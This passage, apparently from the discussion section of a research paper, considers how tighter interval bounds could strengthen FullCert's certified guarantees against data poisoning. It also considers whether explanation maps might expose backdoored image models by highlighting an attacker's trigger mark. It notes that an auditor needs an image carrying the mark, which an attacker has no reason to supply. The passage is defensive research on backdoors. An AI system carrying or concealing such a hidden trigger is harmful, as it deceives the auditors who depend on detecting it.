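Tighter bounds could make guarantees against poisoning more useful, since interval errors are currently the main limit on FullCert. Explanations might expose some poisoned models sooner. If an image contains the attacker's mark, a faithful explanation map should highlight it, as it would highlight a hospital's label on an X-ray. But an auditor would need an image with the mark, and the attacker has no reason to supply one before using the mark.
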